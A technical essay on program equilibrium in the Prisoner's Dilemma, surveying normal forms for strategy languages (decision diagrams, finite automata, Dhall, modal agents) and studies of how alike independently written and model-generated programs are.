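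Some differences between languages also affect behavior. A C string ends at the first `'\0'`, but a Python string can contain that character and continue. If two submissions are identical up to a `'\0'` and different after it, `strcmp` treats them as equal and Python's string comparison doesn't. A cooperator that uses `strcmp` is therefore not equivalent to one that uses Python's comparison, and a sound normalizer must give them different normal forms. Banning `'\0'` from submitted programs would remove this difference.

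A shared target makes it easier to support many languages. For ten languages, the game needs ten translators to the intermediate code, instead of a comparison method for each of the 45 pairs. The game could also require players to submit intermediate code. Players could then write in any language with a suitable compiler, and `me` and `opp` would contain intermediate code, so neither program would need to read the other's original language. The programs would again share an agreed language, as Tennenholtz's do, but a lower-level one. Players would still have to choose methods that compile to the same code.

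## Strategy languages in which equivalent programs share one normal form

No normalizer for a general-purpose programming language is both sound and complete, because program equivalence is undecidable. Some smaller languages do have such a normalizer because their programs can do less. The question is how much expressive power players have to give up to use one.

In most of these languages, a program can't read its opponent's text. Instead, the referee answers a fixed question about the opponent and passes the answer to the program as an input. For a cooperator, the natural question is whether the two programs have the same normal form. The referee can normalize both programs before it knows the answer, even though they use it, by treating the answer as an unknown input, called `match` below. It then fills in the answer before running them.

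### Decision diagrams for yes-or-no rules

Suppose a strategy can use only a fixed list of yes-or-no facts. One is `match`, and another is `early`, which is true if the opponent submitted its program at least a day before the deadline. One author writes this rule:

```text
if early:
    if match: C, else D
else:
    if match: C, else D
```

As a tree, the rule has three tests and four endpoints. Bryant (1986), in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, represents such rules as graphs that test the facts in the same order on every path. Three steps reduce a graph to its smallest form:

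1. Merge endpoints with the same move. The four endpoints become one C and one D.
2. Merge tests of the same fact that lead to the same places. The two tests of `match` become one.
3. Delete any test whose two answers lead to the same place. This removes the test of `early`.

A single test of `match` remains, and it leads to C if true and D if false. This is the normalizing cooperator. A rule that tests for a mismatch and lists D first has the same diagram.

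Once the order of the facts is fixed, two rules have the same reduced diagram exactly when they give the same move for every combination of answers. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, points out that this makes equivalence easy to test. In a program game, the normal form is complete only if every combination can occur. For example, if the facts were "the opponent's text has under 100 characters" and "the opponent's text has under 200 characters", the first could never be true while the second was false. Two rules that differed only in that case would behave alike but have different diagrams.

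The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order in which it tests the facts. Take a rule that cooperates if both facts in at least one of ten pairs are true. Testing the two facts in each pair one after the other gives a diagram with 20 tests. Testing one fact from every pair before any of their partners gives one with 2,046. For some rules, every order gives a diagram that grows exponentially with the number of facts. A method that normalized every rule quickly would also solve every problem in the class NP quickly, so such a method is unlikely to exist. Bryant reports that the diagrams stay manageable in most applications.

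A tournament referee can build all the diagrams in one shared table. Brace, Rudell and Bryant describe a software package that uses a hash table to store each function only once. Two equivalent rules then point to the same place in memory, and comparing them takes a single step.

Players' rules can use only the facts on the list. Two facts give four combinations of answers, so only 16 different rules are possible. A rule cannot search the opponent's text, count anything or remember an earlier game unless the referee supplies the result as a fact.

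### Decision trees with conditions on the opponent's moves

Van der Hoek and colleagues make strategies depend on what the opponent does instead of how its program is written. In their language, a strategy is a finite binary tree with one level for each round. Each node below the root has a move, and each branch has a condition that must hold for the player to take it. A condition can refer to past, present or future moves by any player. For example, Tit for Tat cooperates if "this is the first round, or the opponent cooperated in the last round", and defects otherwise.

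Since a condition can refer to a move that the opponent is making at the same time, the tree doesn't calculate a move from inputs as an ordinary program does. An outcome is *coherent* if every move in it satisfies the condition on its branch. For the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a strategy therefore comes down to the pairs of moves that it allows:

| Condition for cooperating | Allowed pairs (own move, opponent's move) |
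|---|---|
| The opponent cooperates | CC, DD |
| It is not the case that the opponent defects | CC, DD |
| If I cooperate, the opponent cooperates | CC |
| I defect | None |

The top two conditions are worded differently but allow the same pairs, so they are interchangeable. The set of allowed pairs is a complete normal form, because two strategies with different sets have different coherent outcomes against an opponent whose condition is "I cooperate", which allows all four pairs.

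Under van der Hoek and colleagues' definition, two players who both use the third condition can't both defect, contrary to the claim in their paper. If both defected, "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates" would be true, so each player should have cooperated.

Some pairs of strategies don't determine a single outcome. If two players each cooperate if the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent outcomes. If one player copies the other's move and the other does the opposite, no outcome is coherent. A game that uses this language must either have a rule for such cases or ban conditions that depend on each other in a circle. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that without such circles there is exactly one coherent outcome. This result covers any game in which the conditions refer only to past moves.

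In longer games, the conditions can include words such as "eventually". Because the number of rounds is fixed, Van der Hoek and colleagues can translate "the opponent eventually cooperates" into "the opponent cooperates in round 1, or in round 2", and so on to the last round. Each condition then becomes a yes-or-no formula about individual moves, and a decision diagram can represent all the outcomes a strategy allows. A ten-round game for two players has 20 moves and about a million possible outcomes, so the diagram can become large.

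Finding the outcome can also be slow. A computer can quickly check whether a given outcome is coherent, but determining whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete.

In this language, players can no longer distinguish two opponents that make the same moves. They can't write the exact-match cooperator unless the game adds `match` as another condition. They also can't play a game with no fixed end, because the trees are finite.

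### Finite automata for repeated games

A finite automaton can play a repeated game of any length. It has a fixed number of states, and each state has a move and an arrow to the next state for each move that the opponent can make. This four-state machine starts in state 1:

| State | Move | Next state if the opponent plays C | Next state if the opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 2 | 3 |
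| 2 | C | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | D | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | D | 1 | 3 |

It plays Tit for Tat, but with twice as many states as it needs. A normalizer can find its smallest form as follows:

1. **Delete states that the machine can't reach.** State 1 leads to 2 and 3, and state 2 leads to 4, so all four stay.
2. **Group the states by move.** States 1 and 2 play C, so they form group A. States 3 and 4 play D and form group B.
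3. **Compare the arrows within each group.** From states 1 and 2, C leads to group A and D leads to group B. The same is true of states 3 and 4.
4. **Split any group whose members' arrows lead to different groups, and repeat step 3.** Here there is nothing to split.
5. **Replace each group with one state.** State A plays C and state B plays D. From either state, the machine goes to A if the opponent cooperates and to B if it defects.

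The result is the usual two-state Tit for Tat. To make the states' names irrelevant, the normalizer can number the states in the order it reaches them from the start state, always following the arrow for C first. Two machines then have the same normal form exactly when they respond the same way to every sequence of moves.

Changing one arrow shows why step 3 is necessary. Suppose state 4 leads to state 3 instead of state 1 when the opponent cooperates, so the machine sometimes keeps defecting after the opponent cooperates again. States 3 and 4 now belong in separate groups. States 1 and 2 must then be separated too, because D leads from one to state 3 and from the other to state 4. No states merge, so the altered machine's normal form differs from Tit for Tat's.

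This method is fast. Each repetition creates at least one new group, so a machine with 1,000 states needs fewer than 1,000 repetitions, each of which checks 2,000 arrows. John Hopcroft's 1971 algorithm is even faster, taking time proportional to n log n for n states.

Two copies of Tit for Tat aren't an equilibrium if both players know when the game ends. Over ten rounds with the usual payoffs, each gets 30, but a player who defects in the last round gets 32. Adding an input before the first round, `match`, that tells the machine whether the two normal forms match fixes this. The machine starts in a state with no move, then goes to a state that always cooperates if they match and to one that always defects if they don't. A player who switches to a machine with a different normal form gets at most 10.

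Players can't express strategies that need unlimited memory. Van der Hoek and colleagues give the example of answering every defection with two defections. If the opponent defects many times in a row, the machine has to count the defections it has yet to make, and a fixed number of states can't hold a count that has no upper limit. Even a limited count can take many states, since a machine that cooperates until the opponent has defected k times needs k + 1 states.

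Adding counters with no upper limit would remove this restriction. But Marvin Minsky proved that a machine with two such counters can simulate any computer program, so equivalence would again be undecidable with two or more.

### Functional languages in which every program halts

A typed functional language can be much closer to ordinary programming and still guarantee that every program halts. Dhall, a language for configuration files, is one that people use in practice. Winitzki (2025), in *Programming in System Fω using Dhall*, describes it as an implementation of System Fω, a typed lambda calculus, with some additional features. This is a cooperator in Dhall:

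```text
λ(match : Bool) → if match then "C" else "D"
```

Another author writes it with a helper function and an unnecessary test:

```text
let choose = λ(a : Text) → λ(b : Text) → λ(test : Bool) →
      if test then a else b
in  λ(same : Bool) → choose "C" "D" (same && True)
```

*Normalization by evaluation* reduces the longer program to the shorter one by running it before its input is known:

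1. The evaluator stores `choose` as a function that it can call.
2. It puts a placeholder, x, in the position of the unknown input `same` and runs the body of the main function.
3. It simplifies `x && True` to x and calls `choose`. The result is `if x then "C" else "D"`. It can't choose a branch without knowing x, so it keeps the whole expression.
4. It converts the result back into program text, with x as the function's parameter.

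The two programs now differ only in the parameter's name, and consistent renaming removes that difference. Dhall's evaluator works this way. It evaluates inside functions as well as on finished values, so it can replace a call that applies an unknown function `f` to each member of `[1, 2, 3]` with `[f 1, f 2, f 3]`.

#### What evaluation identifies

Evaluation removes helper functions, temporary variables and calculations with known results. Beyond that, it identifies only what the language's simplification rules cover:

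| Expressions | Same normal form in Dhall? |
|---|---|
| `n + 0` and `n` | Yes |
| `x && x` and `x` | Yes |
| Records with the same fields in a different order | Yes |
| `x && y` and `y && x` | No |
| `if match then "C" else "D"` and `if match == False then "D" else "C"` | No |
| `Natural/even (n + n)` and `True` | No |

The last example comes from Dhall's tutorial. The sum of a number and itself is always even, but Dhall has no rule that establishes this. A decision diagram would catch the other two missed equivalences.

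Extra rules could fix these cases, but no set of rules could give all equivalent Dhall programs the same normal form, even though every Dhall program has one because it is guaranteed to halt. For any general-purpose program M, a Dhall function can take a number n, simulate M for n steps, and return D if M has halted by then and C if it hasn't. This function returns C for every n if and only if M never halts. If equivalent programs always shared a normal form, comparing this function's normal form with that of a function that always returns C would therefore solve the halting problem.

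Smaller typed languages can have complete normal forms. If every input has a finite type such as `Bool`, a normalizer can list the result for each possible input. The simply typed lambda calculus, which has functions but no built-in numbers or loops, also has complete normal forms if its basic types can stand for sets of any size. The normalizer must also treat `f` and `λx. f x` as the same function.

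#### Dhall's integrity hash

Dhall already compares programs by their normal forms when an author attaches a hash to an import. It checks the imported expression's types, evaluates it completely, and hashes the result, then rejects the import if the hashes don't match. In the tutorial's example, the imported file contains the number 1. Adding a comment or replacing the number with `if True then 1 else 2` leaves the hash unchanged, but changing the number to 2 changes it.

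Winitzki writes that the hash stays the same under any valid refactoring, meaning any rewrite that preserves behavior. This claim is too strong, because replacing `Natural/even (n + n)` with `True` preserves behavior but changes the hash. For a cooperator, such a hash change is the safer kind of error, because it causes missed matches rather than false ones.

The hash also depends on the version of Dhall. According to Dhall's changelog, version 1.17.0 changed every existing hash by hashing a binary encoding instead of text, and new simplification rules in later versions change the hashes of the code they affect. As with LLVM, the rules of the game have to specify one version.

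#### Costs and limits

Dhall's tutorial warns that a program's evaluation time has no upper bound. A short program can also have an enormous normal form. If the first line defines a text of one character and each of the next 40 lines joins the previous text to itself, the result has about a trillion characters. For the simply typed lambda calculus, Richard Statman proved in 1979 that the time needed to compare programs can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. A referee therefore has to set a limit on evaluation steps and reject programs that exceed it.

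In any language where every program halts, players also can't write a program that runs every possible opponent. Suppose the language had a function `run(text, input)` that returned the move of any program in the language. A player could then write a program that calculates `run(opp, opp)` and plays the opposite move. Given its own text as `opp`, this program would have to play the opposite of its own move, which is impossible. Dhall also has no operation for comparing two texts, so the referee would have to supply `match`.

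### Modal agents

In the programs that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, the primitive condition is instead whether there is a proof that the opponent will cooperate. The notation □A means "Peano arithmetic proves A", where Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The simplest modal agent, FairBot, cooperates if □(the opponent cooperates with FairBot).

PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. For this proof it uses a stronger system, which adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. In general, a modal agent's move depends only on statements inside □, which can describe the opponent's moves against the agent itself or against a fixed list of simpler modal agents.

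#### Calculating moves without searching for proofs

Modal agents don't need to search for proofs, which could take an extremely long time. Their conditions belong to provability logic, which describes how □ behaves, and a computer can evaluate them in numbered steps. □A is true at step n if A is true at every earlier step. There are no steps before step 0, so every statement that begins with □ is true there. PrudentBot's second condition uses the stronger system, so its evaluation leaves out step 0. The values eventually stop changing, and the final value is the agent's actual move.

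CooperateBot in this table always cooperates, and each entry is the first-named agent's move:

| Step | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | C | D | C |
| 2 | C | D | D |
| 3 and later | C | D | D |

FairBot cooperates with its copy at step 0, which makes its condition true at step 1 and, likewise, at every later step. DefectBot defects at step 0, so FairBot's condition fails from step 1 on. PrudentBot takes one step longer to defect against CooperateBot because its second condition ignores step 0.

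If a match involves m statements that begin with □, the calculation settles the moves within m steps. Each of these statements can change from true to false but never back, and if nothing changes in one step, nothing will change later. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, provides a Haskell program that calculates the moves efficiently.

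#### Deciding whether two agents are equivalent

Calculating one match is easier than deciding whether two agents behave alike against every opponent. Comparing their final moves isn't enough, because a third agent can still treat them differently. For example, suppose an agent cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction. When a match is calculated step by step, this agent cooperates at step 0 and defects at every later step, so its final move is always to defect. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that it will defect, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove its own consistency. A third agent that cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot would cooperate with DefectBot and defect against the first agent, although both always defect.

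A normalizer that keeps such agents apart has to compare their moves at every step. This comparison is finite for agents that refer to no other agents, because each is a rule that turns the opponent's earlier moves into its own next move. If two rules contain m □ symbols between them and ever differ, they differ on some sequence of at most m + 1 steps. With ten symbols, that means checking at most 2,048 sequences of 11 steps. Since this check decides equivalence, the normal form can be the shortest equivalent formula. The number of sequences doubles with each additional symbol, so this is much slower than calculating a single match.

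Agents that refer to other agents are harder to compare. JustBot, another example from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. It makes the same moves as FairBot against every opponent, but its formula refers to FairBot by name, while FairBot's refers to itself. A normalizer that treats "moves against FairBot" and "moves against JustBot" as unrelated inputs would fail to recognize that the two agents are equivalent.

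Merging JustBot with FairBot is sound, but JustBot is less safe to submit than FairBot if opponents can read program texts. An opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text would defect against JustBot, while JustBot would cooperate and get 0. Barasz and colleagues prove that modal agents treat two opponents alike if Peano arithmetic proves that those opponents always make the same moves, so no modal agent can exploit JustBot this way.

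The exact-match cooperator isn't a modal agent, because it treats its own text differently from a copy with different spacing. A modal agent also can't use a condition about all possible agents, such as "cooperate with any opponent that no program can exploit". Barasz and colleagues leave open whether a larger language could include such conditions and remain tractable.

Modal agents can cooperate without having the same normal form. Two FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do FairBot and PrudentBot, even though those two behave differently against CooperateBot.

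## How much independently written code the normal forms bring together

Two programs can behave alike because one is an edited copy of the other, or because two people wrote them separately for the same purpose. The success rates in the earlier sections, such as those for JPlag and optimizing compilers, are mostly for edited copies. Players who can't coordinate write their programs separately, and such programs share a normal form far less often than edited copies do.

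### Separate solutions to the same task

Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel (2010), in *Code Similarities Beyond Copy & Paste*, had about 400 computer science undergraduates write the same Java function, alone or in teams of two or three. The function splits a string of email addresses into single addresses and sorts them into valid and invalid. Tutors supervised the work to prevent copying between teams. Of the 156 solutions, 109 compiled and passed the tests. The shortest had 8 statements and the longest 55.

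The researchers ran two clone detectors, ConQAT and Deckard, on the solutions. ConQAT compares tokens, while Deckard compares syntax trees. They counted two programs as a full match if the detected clones covered at least 90% of their statements, and as a partial match if the programs shared any clone of about five statements or more. Deckard couldn't parse newer Java features, so it processed only 50 of the programs.

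| Detector | Clone types accepted | Pairs with a partial match | Pairs with a full match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConQAT | 1 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ConQAT | 1 and 2 | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| ConQAT | 1 to 3 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Deckard | 1 and 2 | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Deckard | 1 to 3 | 9.7% | 0.8% |

These settings were much looser than a cooperating program could accept. For type 3 clones, ConQAT accepted edits amounting to a third of a clone's length. Even so, removing differences in layout and names would have made almost none of these programs match.

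Code that behaves the same is more often syntactically similar when it comes from a single project. Juergens and colleagues cite work by Jiang and colleagues, who ran fragments of the Linux kernel on random inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs. About 58% of the code they found this way was syntactically different, so a clone detector could match the other 42%. Programmers on one project can copy from each other and follow the same conventions, which the students could not do.

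#### What a perfect normalizer could have done

The two detectors don't apply rewrite rules like those in the earlier sections, so their results understate what a strong normalizer could achieve. Juergens and colleagues therefore compared 55 pairs of solutions by hand and sorted the differences into six categories.

| Difference | Example from the solutions | Within reach of known techniques? |
|---|---|---|
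| Syntax | One `if` with two conditions, or two separate `if` statements | Yes |
| Organization | A result stored in a variable, or used directly | Yes |
| Generality | A variable declared as `List`, or as `ArrayList` | Yes |
| Order | A list created before or after unrelated lines | Yes |
| Unnecessary code | A debugging message | Yes |
| Algorithm or data structure | Text split by a library function, or by a hand-written loop | No |

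In 51 of the 55 pairs, the programs used different algorithms or data structures. The other 4 pairs, or 7%, differed only in ways that known techniques could remove. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 2% to 18%.

The 7% is also a generous estimate. The researchers counted a category as removable even if existing techniques handled only part of it, and they ignored differences in behavior that the tests had missed. A sound normalizer would have to give programs with such differences separate normal forms.

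The first step of the task was to split the string, and the students did this in at least five ways. Some called Java's `split` function, some used its `StringTokenizer` class, and others wrote one of three different loops. The C cooperators that compared texts in different ways had the same problem on a smaller scale.

#### A larger study with contest programs

All 109 programs solved the same problem in the same language. *How are functionally similar code clones syntactically different?* (Wagner and colleagues, 2016) covers 14 problems from Google Code Jam, an annual programming contest, with 100 Java solutions and 100 C solutions to each. That makes 2,800 programs in total and, in each language, 69,300 pairs of solutions to the same problem.

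They ran the same two detectors and allowed full matches to differ by up to 16 lines. The detectors found no full matches in Java and only a few in C. They found even a partial match in fewer than 16% of the pairs.

Wagner and colleagues also tried CCCD, a tool that looks for C functions with the same behavior. It explores each function's possible paths by combining tests with symbolic inputs, then compares the results rather than the source text. Its creators had reported that it found 92% of the type 4 clones in a set of small benchmarks. On the contest programs, it found about one pair in a thousand.

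The researchers then examined 70 pairs that the detectors had missed. The table gives the share of pairs with each kind of difference.

| Difference | Java | C |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 96% | 76% |
| Libraries | 86% | 73% |
| Input and output | 83% | 38% |
| Data structures | 72% | 66% |
| Object-oriented design | 71% | Not applicable |

Programs at the mildest level of algorithmic difference differ only in syntax, which a normalizer might handle. But in the typical Java pair, the researchers saw no similarity between the algorithms.

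### What the figures mean for a short cooperator

The contest programs averaged 46 lines in C and 94 in Java, while the normalizing cooperator has five lines. Someone writing a shorter program has fewer choices to make. If two authors have an 80% chance of agreeing on each choice that the normalizer can't undo, their chance of agreeing on all of them is about 33% (0.8⁵) when there are five such choices and about 1% when there are twenty.

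With the payoffs used throughout, two authors whose programs match with probability m can each expect 1 + 2m. That is 1.66 with five choices and 1.02 with twenty. If cooperators matched at the highest rate the students' programs could have reached, the expected payoff would be about 1.15. Rivers and Koedinger's results fit this pattern, since their rules removed most of the variation in one very simple exercise but little in a more complicated one.

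The rules of a game can also leave programmers fewer choices. They fix the form of a program's input and output, which differed in most of the Java pairs, and they can supply the important functions. Juergens and colleagues mention a study by Al-Ekram and colleagues, who searched for similar code in separate open-source projects and found it mainly where the code had to be written a certain way to use a common library. Supplying N as a built-in command in a game also makes separately written programs more similar.

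Separately written code may also differ in rare cases that its programmers never considered. Juergens and colleagues found a class in the reference manager JabRef that did nearly the same job as one in a well-known library but failed to close one of its output streams. A sound normalizer has to give the two classes different normal forms.

### A tournament of 21 programs

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs written in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move. Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once.

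Participants noticed that three entries always cooperated and two others chose each move with probability one half. That makes four pairs with the same behavior, out of 210. In the official run, the three unconditional cooperators got different scores (24, 28 and 26 points) because some of their opponents moved at random. When a participant repeated the tournament 100 times, the three cooperators' average scores were all between 26.06 and 26.12.

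A normalizer might have merged some of these pairs, but this wouldn't have changed their moves, since none of the five programs based its move on the opponent's code. The programs that did examine their opponents used many different rules for when to cooperate. A sound normalizer can't merge programs with different strategies, even if their authors had similar goals.

Results alone would also have been a poor way to tell which programs were equivalent. One entry defected against all 20 opponents, and a participant described it as functionally identical to a program that always defects. Its author explained that it tested whether the opponent could correctly reproduce its own source code and, if so, simulated the opponent and copied its move. It would have cooperated with a suitable opponent, but none of the 20 was suitable.

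#### Attempts to agree on a text

Before the deadline, one participant tried to solve the coordination problem by posting a template. Any program built on the template would cooperate with programs that matched it and treat all other programs however its author liked. The first version had bugs, and the organizer then ruled that copying another person's code broke the limit of one entry per person.

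The limit prevented one person from entering a large number of copies, but it also removed the easiest way to get matching texts. Contestants could still describe their programs' behavior to each other. A strong normalizer would be most useful under rules like these, where authors can agree on a strategy but must write the code separately.

Other participants proposed simpler signals. One suggested cooperating with any program containing a particular ten-digit number. After the tournament, an entrant whose program tried to recognize itself invited future contestants to put the word `LightninRoy` in their source code. As with comments, a defector can copy such a token as easily as a cooperator can.

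The entry that finished last had already relied on individual words. It cooperated with programs that contained `quine` and with those that contained neither `eval` nor `thread`. It therefore cooperated with the entry that defected against everyone, because that entry contained `quine`.

### How alike programs written by language models are

Two players who ask language models to write their programs may get more similar texts than two human authors would. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares programs that models wrote for the same tasks. In C++, the average similarity was 0.76 if the same model wrote both programs and 0.55 if different models did. Using the same prompting strategy raised the similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03, so the choice of model mattered much more.

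*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written code, offers three hypotheses for why different models write similar programs. The models learn from overlapping collections of code, most have similar architectures, and contest problems have few valid solutions. The last would apply even more strongly to a five-line cooperator.

The probability that two normal forms match depends on how often each normal form occurs, which an average similarity doesn't show. An average of 0.76 could come from many identical pairs and a few very different ones, or from pairs that are all slightly different. If a model produces one normal form 70% of the time and three others 10% of the time each, two independent runs match with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, and two players who use the model can each expect a payoff of 2.04.

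*Measuring LLM Code Generation Stability via Structural Entropy* (2025) proposes a related measure, structural entropy, which is higher when the syntax trees a model produces vary more in structure. Someone designing a normalizer could measure this variation before and after adding a rewrite rule to see whether the rule is worth having.

Even the same model with the same prompt can produce different programs. In *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025), researchers repeatedly asked a model to repair faulty code at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The repaired versions of a program that reverses a list were nearly alike, but those of a sorting program differed widely. Two players therefore can't count on getting the same text by agreeing on a model, a prompt and a temperature.

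The distinction between edited and independent code also holds for models. In *code_transformed* (2025), models that saw only a programming problem wrote solutions that differed strongly from those of human programmers, but when they also saw a human solution, they imitated its style closely. Publishing a reference cooperator for everyone to adapt would therefore probably produce more matches than standardizing the prompt, because the resulting programs would be edited copies of one text.

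### Similarity-based programs that cooperated

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested whether separately generated programs could cooperate despite differences in their code. The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that examine the opponent's source code and cooperate if it is similar enough. In each of ten runs, the model wrote two programs independently, and the two then played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs cooperated in 342 of their 400 moves (85.5%).

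The programs may have cooperated without recognizing each other's code, because the prompt gave them other reasons to cooperate. It recommended starting with cooperation and suggested Tit for Tat as a fallback if analyzing the code was inconclusive. Two copies of Tit for Tat cooperate in every round without reading any code. The prompt also suggested that a very short opponent might deserve cooperation, and this would apply even to a short program that always defects.

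The pattern of moves fits this explanation. After both programs cooperated in a round, they cooperated again in 305 out of 306 cases, so 57 of the 58 defections came in the first round or after a round in which at least one program had defected. Programs that respond to each other's moves would produce this pattern, but so would programs that decide once, from the source code, how to play the whole match.

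Another experiment in the same paper suggests that models tend to rely on past moves when they can. Agents based on Kimi-K2 wrote new programs for each of ten matches after seeing the opponent's previous program. Their programs analyzed the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents gradually replaced this analysis with simple rules such as variants of Tit for Tat.

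The similarity experiment also didn't test what happens against an exploiter that imitates a cooperator's text and then defects. Both programs in every match came from the same model and the same instructions.

A one-shot game would give a clearer answer, because the programs would have no past moves to rely on. The researchers could also replace the opponent's source code with unrelated text and see whether cooperation falls. To test safety, they could add a copy of each program with one line changed so that the copy always defects. They could also normalize the 20 generated programs and count how many of the 190 pairs match.

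### Asking a model whether two programs are equivalent

A player could skip normal forms and ask a language model whether the opponent's program is equivalent to their own. Models can read unfamiliar code well enough to make this plausible. A third version of the strategy-reading test described earlier replaced every identifier with a meaningless string. On that version, o4-mini scored 84.2%, compared with 87.6% on the original code, a difference of about 8 programs out of 239. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, fell from 75.1% to 65.6% even when it reasoned step by step.

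A perfect reader would have treated both versions alike, as would a normalizer that renames consistently. The test also covered only one opponent, which always cooperates. The correct answer is therefore the same for Tit for Tat and for a program that always cooperates, although the two behave very differently against a defector.

*EquiBench* (2025) comes closer to the question a cooperator has to answer. It tests whether models can tell if two programs produce identical outputs for all possible inputs, using 2,400 pairs, some equivalent and some not. Even a high score wouldn't show that a model is safe to rely on, because the pairs aren't chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses. An opponent in a program game could write defectors and test them privately on the same model until it accepted one. If the model wrongly accepted 1% of them, the opponent would need about 100 attempts on average.

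A model's answers, like those of a similarity threshold, may also not be transitive. If they vary from run to run, the model might even reject an exact copy. Models newer than those tested in 2025 will make fewer mistakes, but a cooperator needs a guarantee that covers texts written to deceive it.

One way to get that guarantee is to have the model write a formal proof that the two programs are equivalent and have a proof checker verify it. If the model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the programs go unmatched, but nobody gets exploited. The model could then recognize equivalent programs that use different algorithms, which no fixed list of rewrite rules would cover.

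Proof-based and simulation-based cooperators don't match code at all. Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation-based programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave the same, and Duclaux and colleagues analyze DupocBot, which cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate, whatever the opponent's code looks like. Programmers who use these approaches don't have to agree on a text or an algorithm. But simulation-based programs need a way to avoid simulating each other forever, and it may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network.
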